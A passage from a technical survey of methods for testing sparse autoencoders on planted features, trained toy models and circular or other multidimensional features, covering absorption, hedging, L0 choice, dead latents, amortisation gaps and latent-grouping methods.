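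The paper's proof shows why training favours this solution. Let δ be the amount of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent's encoder vector is f₁ − δf₂ and the child's decoder vector is f₂ + δf₁. When both features are active, the parent's latent has activation 1 − δ and the child's has activation 1. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises. If decoder vectors must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41.

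The saving is the same as for the red triangle, but the SAE gets it without using a spare latent or giving up another feature. The child never occurs alone, so the SAE never needs a latent for the child's direction alone. Even a very small L1 penalty can therefore cause absorption, and the coefficient in the experiment was only 0.00003.

Matryoshka SAEs are the main remedy researchers have tried. If the first subset contains the parent's latent but not the child's, it has to reconstruct inputs without the child's latent, so the error rises when the parent's latent doesn't fire. But a small subset is also a narrow dictionary, which encourages feature hedging.

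In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance these two effects. They planted one parent feature and three child features, put only the parent's latent in the inner subset, and weighted that subset's loss by β. At β = 0, which gives an ordinary SAE, the parent latent's encoder had negative components along the child features. When the inner loss dominated, these components were positive. At β = 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the dictionary was almost perfect.

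When the children instead fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. The best value, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. These SAEs started from the correct dictionary, so the experiment shows which solutions the loss favours but not whether training would reach them from a random start.

### Too few latents

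In the one-latent test of hedging, where the second feature was active only alongside the first, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. Minimizing reconstruction error alone would produce nearly the same mixture. Without bias terms, the single direction that minimizes the error is the one along which the inputs have the largest average squared length. For the frequencies in that test, this direction contains 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first. Mixing the features lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038.

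Hedging and absorption can both put a parent feature and a child feature in the same latent, so distinguishing hedging from absorption requires the encoder matrix. In hedging, the encoder and decoder contain the same mixture of the two features, whereas in absorption the parent latent's encoder has a negative component of the child feature that its decoder lacks.

A stronger L1 penalty corrects a mixed latent only in some cases. Chanin and colleagues tested a second feature that was active on 20% of inputs with the first feature and 10% of inputs without it. The latent was mixed at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but correct at 0.1. The mixed latent also fired when only the second feature was active, and under the larger penalty these extra firings raised the loss more than mixing lowered it. The penalty did not remove mixing in a strict hierarchy, where the second feature is never active without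 the first, or with negatively correlated features, where the mixture contains a negative component that adds no firings.

The more direct control is to add a latent, though in a hierarchy this may replace hedging with absorption.

### The wrong L0

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix them if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated to each other.

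A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for features two through five each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no components of one another. The added components were negative when the correlations between features were negative, and there were none when the features were uncorrelated. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

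In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, training an SAE at an L0 of 5 produced mixtures of features in every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures but left many latents correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction at equal sparsity would select the wrong one.

The paper proves that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum when L0 is too low. Suppose latent i fires on an input where feature j is also active, but the L0 limit stops latent j from firing. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε lets it reconstruct some of feature j. This reduces the squared error by about 2εmᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of features i and j. On other inputs the tilt increases the error, but only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt lowers the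 average error.

This proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. It covers SAEs without biases and predicts positive mixing even for independent or negatively correlated features, as long as they sometimes occur together. The decoder bias probably accounts for the difference, because it can supply the average amount of the missing feature. The latents then only have to represent deviations from that average, which can be positive or negative.

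With planted features, the tester can calculate the true L0. To find it without that knowledge, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs at several L0 values and compute the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

Latents that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions, which raises c_dec. In the 50-feature test, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the researchers made the features overlap by fitting them into 40 dimensions, c_dec was still lowest near the true L0.

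The right L0 depends on the dictionary's width. With only 25 latents, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the latents contained some hedging.

The curve can be flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are too low. The method could also favor the wrong dictionary if the true features of related things point in similar directions, because the correct dictionary would then not have the least similar latents.

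Starting with a high L0 is safer when the right value is uncertain. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong latents, even after 5,000 more steps at 11, the right value. The improved SAE that Claude developed for SynthSAEBench also started with a high L0 and lowered it.

### A large constant offset

Some latents match no feature because they have never fired and so learned nothing. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) traced many of these failures to fire to a large constant offset in the activations.

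They give the example of a dimension whose value is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent's initial encoder weight for that dimension is 0.01, the offset adds 10 to its input, so it fires every time. If the weight is −0.01, the offset subtracts 10 and the latent never fires. It then gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so its encoder can't improve.

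In general, a latent's value before the ReLU is

w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where w is its encoder vector and μ is the average activation vector. The first term is the same for every input. The ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ compares the size of this average with the variation around it, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Simon and colleagues derived the expected share of latents that are dead at the start:

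- Never above zero: Φ(−C/γ)
- Never among the k largest, in a TopK SAE: about Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of latents, and C is about 4.26 when the check uses 100,000 inputs. For 8,192 latents, k = 64 and γ = 5, the first formula gives 20% and the second, which includes the latents that never get above zero, gives 94%. In synthetic data with a controlled offset, the share of dead latents rose steadily with γ and closely followed the first formula. The second became accurate when γ was above about 3.

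Training can revive these latents, but slowly. Those that TopK excludes because other latents are larger start to fire as the others shrink. Those that are always negative recover only after the SAE's bias learns the offset, and they never recovered when the researchers froze the bias. An auxiliary loss for dead latents sped up recovery only in the first group.

Subtracting the average activation before training removes the cause. A tester can tell this fault from others by counting dead latents before the first training step, then counting them again after subtracting the mean. A tester can't detect the problem with SynthSAEBench at its standard settings, because its γ is well below 1.

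### Encoder faults and dictionary faults

A poor F1 can mean that the SAE learned the wrong directions, or that it has the right directions but calculates the wrong activations. With planted features, the tester can separate these by replacing one part of the SAE with the truth:

1. Fix the decoder at the true directions and train only the encoder. If the activations are still wrong, the encoder is at fault.
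2. Supply the true activations and train only the decoder. If the directions are still wrong, the encoder can't be the only cause.
3. Keep the learned decoder and calculate the activations by a separate optimisation for each input. If F1 rises, the encoder was wasting a usable dictionary.

Absorption shows why the first and third tests are both useful. The parent's latent fails to fire on some of its inputs. A better encoder wouldn't fix this, although it looks like an encoder fault, because the child's latent alone gives the sparsest reconstruction of those inputs with the learned dictionary. If the decoder were fixed to the true directions, the parent's latent would have to fire on them.

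Even with the right dictionary, an SAE's encoder may not find the best activations for an input. Sparse coding, the older alternative, searches for them separately for each input. An SAE instead learns one encoder for all inputs, an approach called amortised inference, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, a 2026 paper, notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal set of activations every time.

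*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear layer can't always recover the correct activations when there are more features (N) than input dimensions (M) and two or more features can be active at once. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's N outputs are linear functions of the M input dimensions, so they lie in an M-dimensional slice of the N-dimensional space. The correct activations don't fit in any such slice, and applying the same simple nonlinearity to each output can't move all the outputs to the correct values.

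The three arrows 120 degrees apart give a small example. If at most two features are active, the activation vector lies along one arrow or between two, so only one set of feature values is correct. Suppose the first latent computes ReLU(w · x + c). It should output 1 for d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, so w · d₂ and w · d₃ must both be zero. Since the three arrows sum to zero, w · d₁ must also be zero. The latent therefore gives the same output for every input and can't distinguish d₁ from d₂.

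F1 could still be perfect here, because the right latents fire when the arrows themselves are the encoder vectors. But they fire at half strength when two features are active, which would only show up if we compared their strengths with those of the planted features.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active on each input. They compared the SAE's encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has an extra hidden layer, and with methods that optimise the activations for each input. They calculated MCC for activations from the correlation between true and learned activation strengths.

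| Known in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| True strengths | The largest MLP's MCC was about 0.1 higher than the SAE's |
| True directions | The MLP's MCC was nearly 10% higher, and optimising each input did best |
| Neither | Sparse coding was over 10% better on strengths; sparse coding and the MLP were about 10% better on directions |

The last row suggests that a weak encoder can also harm the dictionary, since the two learn together. The gap between the SAE and the MLP was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and the true strengths known.

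These numbers may overstate the problem for current SAEs. The strengths came from a normal distribution, so half would be negative. An encoder ending in a ReLU can't output negative values, whereas sparse coding can. The data also had no correlations, and the main comparison didn't include TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. Linear probes also succeed on SynthSAEBench, so a single linear layer can at least detect most common features there.

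### When a stronger encoder fits noise

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features in SynthSAEBench by reducing the number of dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. This happened even though matching pursuit chooses each latent based on what the previous ones left unexplained, which should make it less limited than a linear encoder.

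A dictionary of random directions, which has learned no features, shows how this can happen. The best of 4,096 random latents removes about 5% of an input's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. After 25 picks, the L0 used in the overlap test, matching pursuit would remove well over half of the squared length in the smaller space and less than a fifth in the larger one.

This is consistent with the amortisation gap. O'Neill and colleagues planted 16 features and could use a dictionary of the right size, while the SAEs on SynthSAEBench had latents for at most a quarter of the features. When a feature has no latent, a stronger encoder can reduce the error only by using latents that belong to other features. Narrow width is a plausible reason why better inference helped in the first test but not the second, though neither study tested this.

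Repeating the overlap test with 16,384 latents would help settle this. If MCC and F1 still fell as explained variance rose, missing latents couldn't be the whole explanation. Either way, the tester should run the same encoder on a random dictionary to see how much of the variance can be explained without learned features.

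## Testing on the hidden layer of a trained toy model

In a trained toy model, the experimenter chooses the features, but training sets their directions. The network may drop some features, merge others, or point two of them in exactly opposite directions. The experimenter can still read the true directions from the network's weights.

### The toy model

Most of these tests use the model that Elhage and colleagues introduced, or a close variant. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

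h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here h is the hidden layer, and Iᵢ is the importance the experimenter assigns to feature i. With Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, for example, each feature is 30% less important than the one before. The experimenter trains an SAE using only h, not x, as input.

Without a ReLU on the output, the network would do best to store only the m most important features. With the ReLU, it can store more when the features are sparse, because the ReLU removes negative interference and a negative bias removes small positive interference.

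Multiplying out the first equation gives h = x₁W₁ + … + xₙWₙ, where Wᵢ is column i of W. Column i is therefore the direction of feature i. This works only because the hidden layer is linear. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested a nonlinear case in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They made data with Conjecture's 2022 recipe, and L1 SAEs recovered the planted directions almost perfectly at suitable penalties. They then passed the data through an untrained two-layer network with a ReLU and trained SAEs on its outputs. The outputs had no known feature directions, so the team could compare only sparsity and explained variance. The outputs looked only slightly sparser than those the network produced from random noise.

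The toy model's output layer has the same form as an SAE's encoder, so its outputs show how well a single layer of this kind can recover each feature. The tester can use them as a baseline for the SAE's activations.

### Which features to score

A column has a length of about 1 if the network stored the feature and about 0 if it dropped it. A dropped feature barely affects h, so no dictionary can recover it. But even a tiny column has a direction, and cosine similarity ignores length, so a tester who doesn't check the column's length would count the feature as one the dictionary missed.

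*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used 32 features in 8 dimensions, with 95% sparsity and the importance of feature i falling as 0.9ⁱ. The network dropped the ten least important features and stored the other 22. If the tester counted all 32, a dictionary that recovered all 22 stored features would score only 69%.

But length isn't always a safe guide. Prieto and colleagues showed that a network can store correlated features with much smaller weights by letting features that occur together help rebuild each other. In the linear version of this solution, the squared column lengths add up to m, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the average squared length would be 0.02, equivalent to a length of about 0.14, so a cutoff near 1 would exclude nearly every word.

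A better criterion is how well a decoder can read the feature from h. Shi and colleagues use

Rᵢ² = 1 − (average squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i)

A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. The tester can set a minimum, such as 0.9, but has to state which kind of decoder was allowed.

The network can also merge features. Elhage and colleagues put three pairs of features in two dimensions, and the two features in each pair were always active together. When each pair was active on roughly 25% to 50% of inputs, the network gave both features in a pair the same direction. No dictionary can separate two features that share a direction, so the tester should count them as one.

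Finally, the toy model needs enough training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where every feature should get its own dimension. At 99% sparsity, 82% of the features still overlapped after 1,500 steps, but none did after 8,000.

### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, two dimensions and enough sparsity, the network arranges the features as a pentagon. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are:

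| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |

An SAE with five latents can use the same five directions. A bias of −0.309 brings the two neighbouring latents to zero, and the ReLU sets the other two to zero, so only latent 1 fires. Its activation is 0.691 rather than 1, but scaling up the encoder and bias can correct this.

However, the bias also sets a feature's reading to zero when the feature's own strength is below 0.309, which happens for 31% of activations if strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A ReLU encoder can't avoid this by dropping the bias, because any encoder vector that gives both neighbours a reading of zero or less also gives feature 1 a negative reading. A TopK SAE with k = 1 doesn't need a bias, because the right latent always has the largest reading.

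Now let features 1 and 3 both be active at strength 1. Their directions are 144 degrees apart, with feature 2 halfway between them, and

d₁ + d₃ = 0.618 d₂

The hidden layer's activation is therefore exactly the same as if feature 2 were active alone at strength 0.618, so no method can distinguish the two cases using only that activation.

Unequal strengths don't help. If feature 1 has strength a and feature 3 has a smaller strength b, then

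a d₁ + b d₃ = (a − b) d₁ + 0.618b d₂

So the same activation could come from features 1 and 2. This second explanation also has a lower L1 penalty, so an SAE would tend to produce it even when it is wrong. Two features could be active at once without ambiguity if there were only three arrows, 120 degrees apart, but with five in the same plane, any two active features produce an activation that a different pair, or a single feature, could also produce at suitable strengths.

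The SAE can still learn the right directions if most inputs that contain any features contain only one. With five independent features, the share of these inputs with two or more active features is:

| Each feature is active on | Nonempty inputs with two or more active features |
|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 20% |
| 5% of inputs | 10% |
| 1% of inputs | 2% |

For n rare features, each active with probability p, this share is roughly (n − 1)p/2, so adding features in two dimensions requires greater sparsity. In larger spaces, several features can be active together without becoming ambiguous, depending on how the network has arranged them. Two features in exactly opposite directions cancel at equal strength in any number of dimensions.

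### A test with dense features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a toy model with four non-sparse features, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape, so each feature was active half the time. The model stored the colours in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes in opposite directions along another.

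The researchers trained L1 SAEs on the two-dimensional hidden layer, trying five learning rates and five penalties. When the colour and shape had equal strengths, most latents pointed between the axes, towards combinations such as "red triangle". Only one of the five runs that the post shows in detail found any true direction. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more consistently. Two versions of a penalty on similar latents didn't help.

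Commenters objected that the SAEs might have found the right answer. In the first dataset, colour and shape always have equal strength, so every activation lies on one of four diagonal lines. Anders agreed that the data's true features were not the ones the team had intended.

The SAE fails more clearly on the second dataset, whose activations fill a square with sides parallel to the colour and shape axes. Positions along the two axes are independent, so independent component analysis could in principle find the axes. The activations vary equally in every direction, so they have no preferred principal components. This contradicts one commenter's explanation that the SAE preferred the diagonals because they were the principal components.

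The L1 penalty explains the preference better. Suppose an SAE has four latents, either along the axes or along the diagonals. Both dictionaries can rebuild every activation exactly, but their average sums of activations differ:

| Data | True axes | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape have equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Strengths vary independently | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| As above, but 75% of inputs have only one feature | 0.63 | 0.77 |

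With independent strengths, the true axes incur a lower penalty once about 22% of inputs contain only one feature. Anders and colleagues tested the 75% case and found the true directions more often, but still not reliably. The penalty is lower for the true directions in that case, so the remaining failures probably come from training. A commenter suggested that SAEs with so few dimensions and parameters get stuck easily. Elhage and colleagues had a similar problem with the toy model itself, which was much harder to train with two hidden dimensions than with three.

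### Tests with sparser features

SAEs do better on sparser data. *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* has students train SAEs on the toy model's hidden layer. Once training includes resampling, which gives dead latents new weights, the SAEs recover all the features the network learned.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the network stored 22 features, of which an average of only about 1.1 were active per input. TopK SAEs recovered all 22 at k = 4 but 11% of them at k = 13, about the same share that 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would recover. However, a later run of the same setup with fully deterministic training recovered 18 of the 22 at k = 13.

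This inconsistency may arise because 8 suitable latents can rebuild any activation in 8 dimensions. With 13 latents, the limit on k hardly constrains the dictionary, so the result may depend on chance differences in training. A tester should keep k well below the number of dimensions, which is easy to overlook in a small model.

The paper also measured the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. It kept the same latents active and readjusted only their activations to minimise reconstruction error. The L1 SAE's activations rose by 22.5% on average, while the TopK SAE's average hardly changed.

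Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether SAEs could find the same features in networks that arranged them differently. They trained pairs of toy models from different random starting points. The models had 64 features, each active on 10% of inputs, and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair mixed the features across neurons differently, so a tester can't reuse one network's directions to score another.

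Their toy model has a ReLU in the hidden layer, so its activations aren't exact sums of feature directions, and the team compared activations instead of directions. At every size, TopK latents tracked the planted features better than single neurons did. With 16 or 32 neurons, the two networks also matched each other much better when the team compared latents instead of neurons. With 8 neurons they matched less well, perhaps because the two networks had stored few of the same features.

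Another use of toy models is to check whether an SAE can estimate how many features a network stores. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, at sparsities from 0.1% to 99.9%. They trained an L1 SAE with 40 latents on each and calculated an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is latent i's share of all activation. Five equally used latents give F = 5. If one latent has 60% of the activation and four have 10% each, F is about 3.4. Across the 100 networks, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values the team calculated from the toy models' weights.

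The estimated number of features can be accurate even when the directions are wrong. In the colour-and-shape test, four equally used latents along the diagonals would give F = 4, the same as four correct ones.

### How trained directions differ from random ones

Trained directions can overlap almost as much as random ones. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a toy model with five dimensions stored 16 or 17 features, and the average absolute cosine similarity between their directions was 0.33, compared with about 0.38 expected for random directions in five dimensions. Trained directions differ from random ones more in which features overlap, and how, than in the average amount of overlap.

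Toy models often store features in opposite pairs, which random directions almost never form. These pairs can inflate a recovery score that ignores sign. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one latent of the k = 4 SAE matched two opposite features with absolute cosines above 0.999. It fired whenever the first feature was active and never for the second, but the score counted both as recovered. The same happened with another pair, so 2 of the 22 features counted as recovered had a matching latent that never fired for them.

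The paper treats this as a fault that better training can't remove. But its matching method picks the latent with the highest absolute cosine, so it could pick one that points opposite to the feature over one that points the right way with a slightly lower absolute cosine. Matching by signed cosine would show whether the dictionary lacks a latent for the second feature.

Correlations between features also affect how their directions are arranged. When Elhage and colleagues put two groups of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular. Features that were active together therefore hardly interfered, which should make their strengths easier to read than if their directions were random. An L1 penalty can still favour latents that combine features, as it did in the red triangle example, where the directions were also perpendicular.

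In the word data of Prieto and colleagues, by contrast, related words had similar directions. They also trained networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. Networks with fewer than six hidden dimensions placed correlated features near each other, while those with six to ten gave pairs of features opposite directions. Changing only the width of the hidden layer can therefore make the same features a different test for an SAE.

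## Testing on circles and other multidimensional features

In the tests so far, every planted feature was a single direction with a varying strength. Some things that a network represents don't fit on one line. The days of the week repeat, so a network can place them around a circle, and a predictor's beliefs about three hidden states fill a triangle. To plant such a feature, the experimenter replaces the single direction with a plane or another small subspace:

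x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ + b

The columns of Vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors that span feature i's subspace, and fᵢ gives the feature's coordinates along them. For a circle, Vᵢ has two columns and fᵢ = (cos θ, sin θ), where the angle θ might stand for the day of the week. Papers often call a smooth curve or surface of this kind a manifold.

### What the tester knows about a circle

The tester knows the circle's plane, the inputs on which the circle is active, and the angle on each of those inputs. But no direction in the plane is the true one, because the generator's two axes are an arbitrary choice.

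One-to-one matching therefore gives meaningless scores. As with the rotated pair in Gerasimov and colleagues' example, a dictionary would get a lower MCC just for using different axes. If eight latents covered the circle evenly, MCC would match two of them to the generator's axes and leave out the other six.

A two-dimensional cloud of points isn't always a single feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds that each have their own direction are never active together.

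A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. For example, if cos θ is 0.6, sin θ must be 0.8 or −0.8. The activations in Anders and colleagues' second colour-and-shape dataset form a square, which is reducible because colour and shape varied independently.

Real data rarely fits these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one part of the feature gives about the other, across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

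### Two ways to cover a circle

Suppose the points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has N evenly spaced latents, only one of which can be active at a time. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest latent, the best activation is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. Averaged over the circle, the unexplained share of the variance is

½ − (N/4π) sin(2π/N) ≈ 3.3/N²

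The error is 5.0% for 8 latents and 1.3% for 16. Doubling the number of latents cuts it to about a quarter, but it never reaches zero.

If two latents can be active together, four are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly. They point in the positive and negative directions along two perpendicular axes. Each axis needs two latents because activations can't be negative. For example, a point at 30 degrees needs an activation of 0.87 on one axis and 0.50 on the other.

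The choice of k can determine which of these solutions a TopK SAE learns. If ten circles are active on each input, k = 10 allows one active latent per circle, which favours many narrow latents. With k = 20, two latents can be active per circle, so the dictionary needs only four latents for each circle, and adding more does not help.

An L1 penalty favours narrow latents even when two can be active. The last column of the table gives the average sum of activations when the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly.

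| Latents | Unexplained variance, one active | Sum of activations, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.01 |

Going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the penalty by 17%, but going from 8 to 16 lowers it by only another 4%. An SAE's encoder can only approximate these ideal activations, so the actual reductions will differ somewhat.

### Recovering circles by grouping latents

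Engels and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on a single planted circle. An SAE with two latents kept both active on every input and used its bias to shift the reconstruction into place. With ten latents, the decoder vectors spread out around the circle, and only some latents were active on each input.

The team then planted two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 latents. The latents that weren't dead lay almost exactly in one plane or the other. The team grouped latents whose decoder vectors pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the inputs using one group at a time, which reproduced both circles almost perfectly.

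This was an easy test because the two circles were never active on the same input, their planes didn't overlap, and the team set the clustering algorithm to find two groups.

The same method also found circles in language models. Engels and colleagues divided the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 groups and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. To check that Mistral used the circle of days, they asked it questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and changed the angle in the plane that the SAE had found. Mistral then scored the answer for the new day higher by an average of 2.01 logits (the scores a model gives to possible next words). The average was 2.58 when they used a plane fitted with labels instead.

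However, the method depends on the SAE covering the circle with many narrow latents. For Mistral, the team linked two latents only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.5. Neighbours among eight evenly spaced latents have a similarity of 0.71, so the method would link them. The four latents of the axis solution have similarities of 0 or −1, so the method would separate them, even though they represent the circle perfectly.

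### Planting many shapes at once

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They planted 48 shapes in 128 dimensions, six of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was the sum of points from a few shapes, plus noise. They gave all the shapes the same average size, since an SAE might otherwise treat small ones as noise. The shapes overlap because their positions are random, but together they span only about 126 of the 128 dimensions, so the test has little of the crowding that superposition usually involves.

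The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents at different values of k and found three patterns:

- At low k, different latents handled different parts of a shape, and unrelated shapes shared latents (shattering).
- At intermediate k, a small fixed group of latents rebuilt the whole shape (capture).
- At high k, many redundant latents were active at each point, and no small group was enough (dilution).

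Bhalla and colleagues measure capture by keeping only as many latents as the shape has dimensions and calculating how much of the shape's variance those latents reconstruct. This score was highest near k = 4.

The test allows too few latents for ordinary SAEs. A circle has two dimensions, but the axis solution needs four latents. Keeping only the two positive ones would reconstruct half the variance, so a perfect dictionary would look poor. Allowing two latents per dimension would fix this. Bhalla and colleagues also tried different numbers of latents for each shape, which would reveal the problem.

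They also found a way to group latents without comparing their directions. They record whether each latent is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) for every input, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. After allowing for all the other latents, Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents on the same shape should have strong couplings, whether positive or negative. For example, the axis latents of a circle often fire together, while narrow latents on opposite sides never do. On the planted data, groups of strongly coupled latents matched the planted shapes, most clearly when k was about 8 to 16.

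Bhalla and colleagues then compared five grouping measures on Llama 3.1 8B, using three latents each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising couplings separated the three groups best, along with a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors failed to separate them. Nine latents are a small sample, but we would expect this failure if the latents weren't narrow and tightly packed.

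None of the SAEs on Llama captured these shapes with a small group of latents. For the years, some latents responded to the last digit and so activated every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Latents from different SAEs had quite different decoder vectors, but their activations on a given shape were much more similar.

### Whether one shape can use up the latents

If an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a common circle more finely, it might do that instead of learning rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing latents among features. If feature i is active with probability pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, the total loss is

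Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ(n) is the loss on feature i with n latents. A simple on-or-off feature needs only one latent. If all features were like this, each extra latent would go to the next most common feature.

A manifold's loss may instead fall gradually, in proportion to n^(−β). Suppose that feature frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), where i is the feature's rank. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features.

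In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents were all allocated to the one manifold.

They then trained SAEs on single planted shapes to see how the loss falls in practice as latents are added. On a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, which fits the axis solution.

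A varying radius is probably more realistic than a fixed one. In the circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2, the radius varied with how strongly the feature was active. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds use up an SAE's latents.

The reason may be the shape of the region where a latent is active. A ReLU latent is active when w · x exceeds a threshold, so in two dimensions it is active on one side of a straight line. If all the points lie on one circle, the line can cut off a narrow arc. But suppose the points vary in radius up to 2, and w has length 1. To be inactive for every point more than 45 degrees from w, the latent needs a threshold of 1.41, which also makes it inactive for every point closer to the centre than 1.41.

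In a TopK SAE with k = 1, the latent closest in angle has the largest activation at every radius, so the SAE might keep adding narrow latents even when the radius varies. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these shapes, so their reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

They leave open whether the problem affects SAEs on real networks, because nobody knows the true α or β. Based on how often latents fire in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, they suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and their own formula gives the slope as −(1 + α), which would make α negative. Manifolds would then not crowd out other features. The slopes are weak evidence, though, since latents may fire at different rates from the true features.

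### Clusters and an encoder built for them

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) planted clusters of points instead of curves. They argue that each type of SAE can isolate only features that match the regions where its latents are active. ReLU and JumpReLU latents can isolate a feature only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. TopK latents can isolate features only if they differ in angle, and a fixed k suits only features with similar numbers of dimensions.

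One test used clusters placed at different distances from the origin in a plane. No straight line could separate the inner clusters from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster, but no more than 0.5 for an inner one.

Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than its intrinsic dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and explained more than 80% of the variance for nearly all of them.

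Hindupur and colleagues designed a new encoder, SpaDE, to handle both problems. Each latent has a point wᵢ in activation space, and the encoder measures how far the input is from each of these points:

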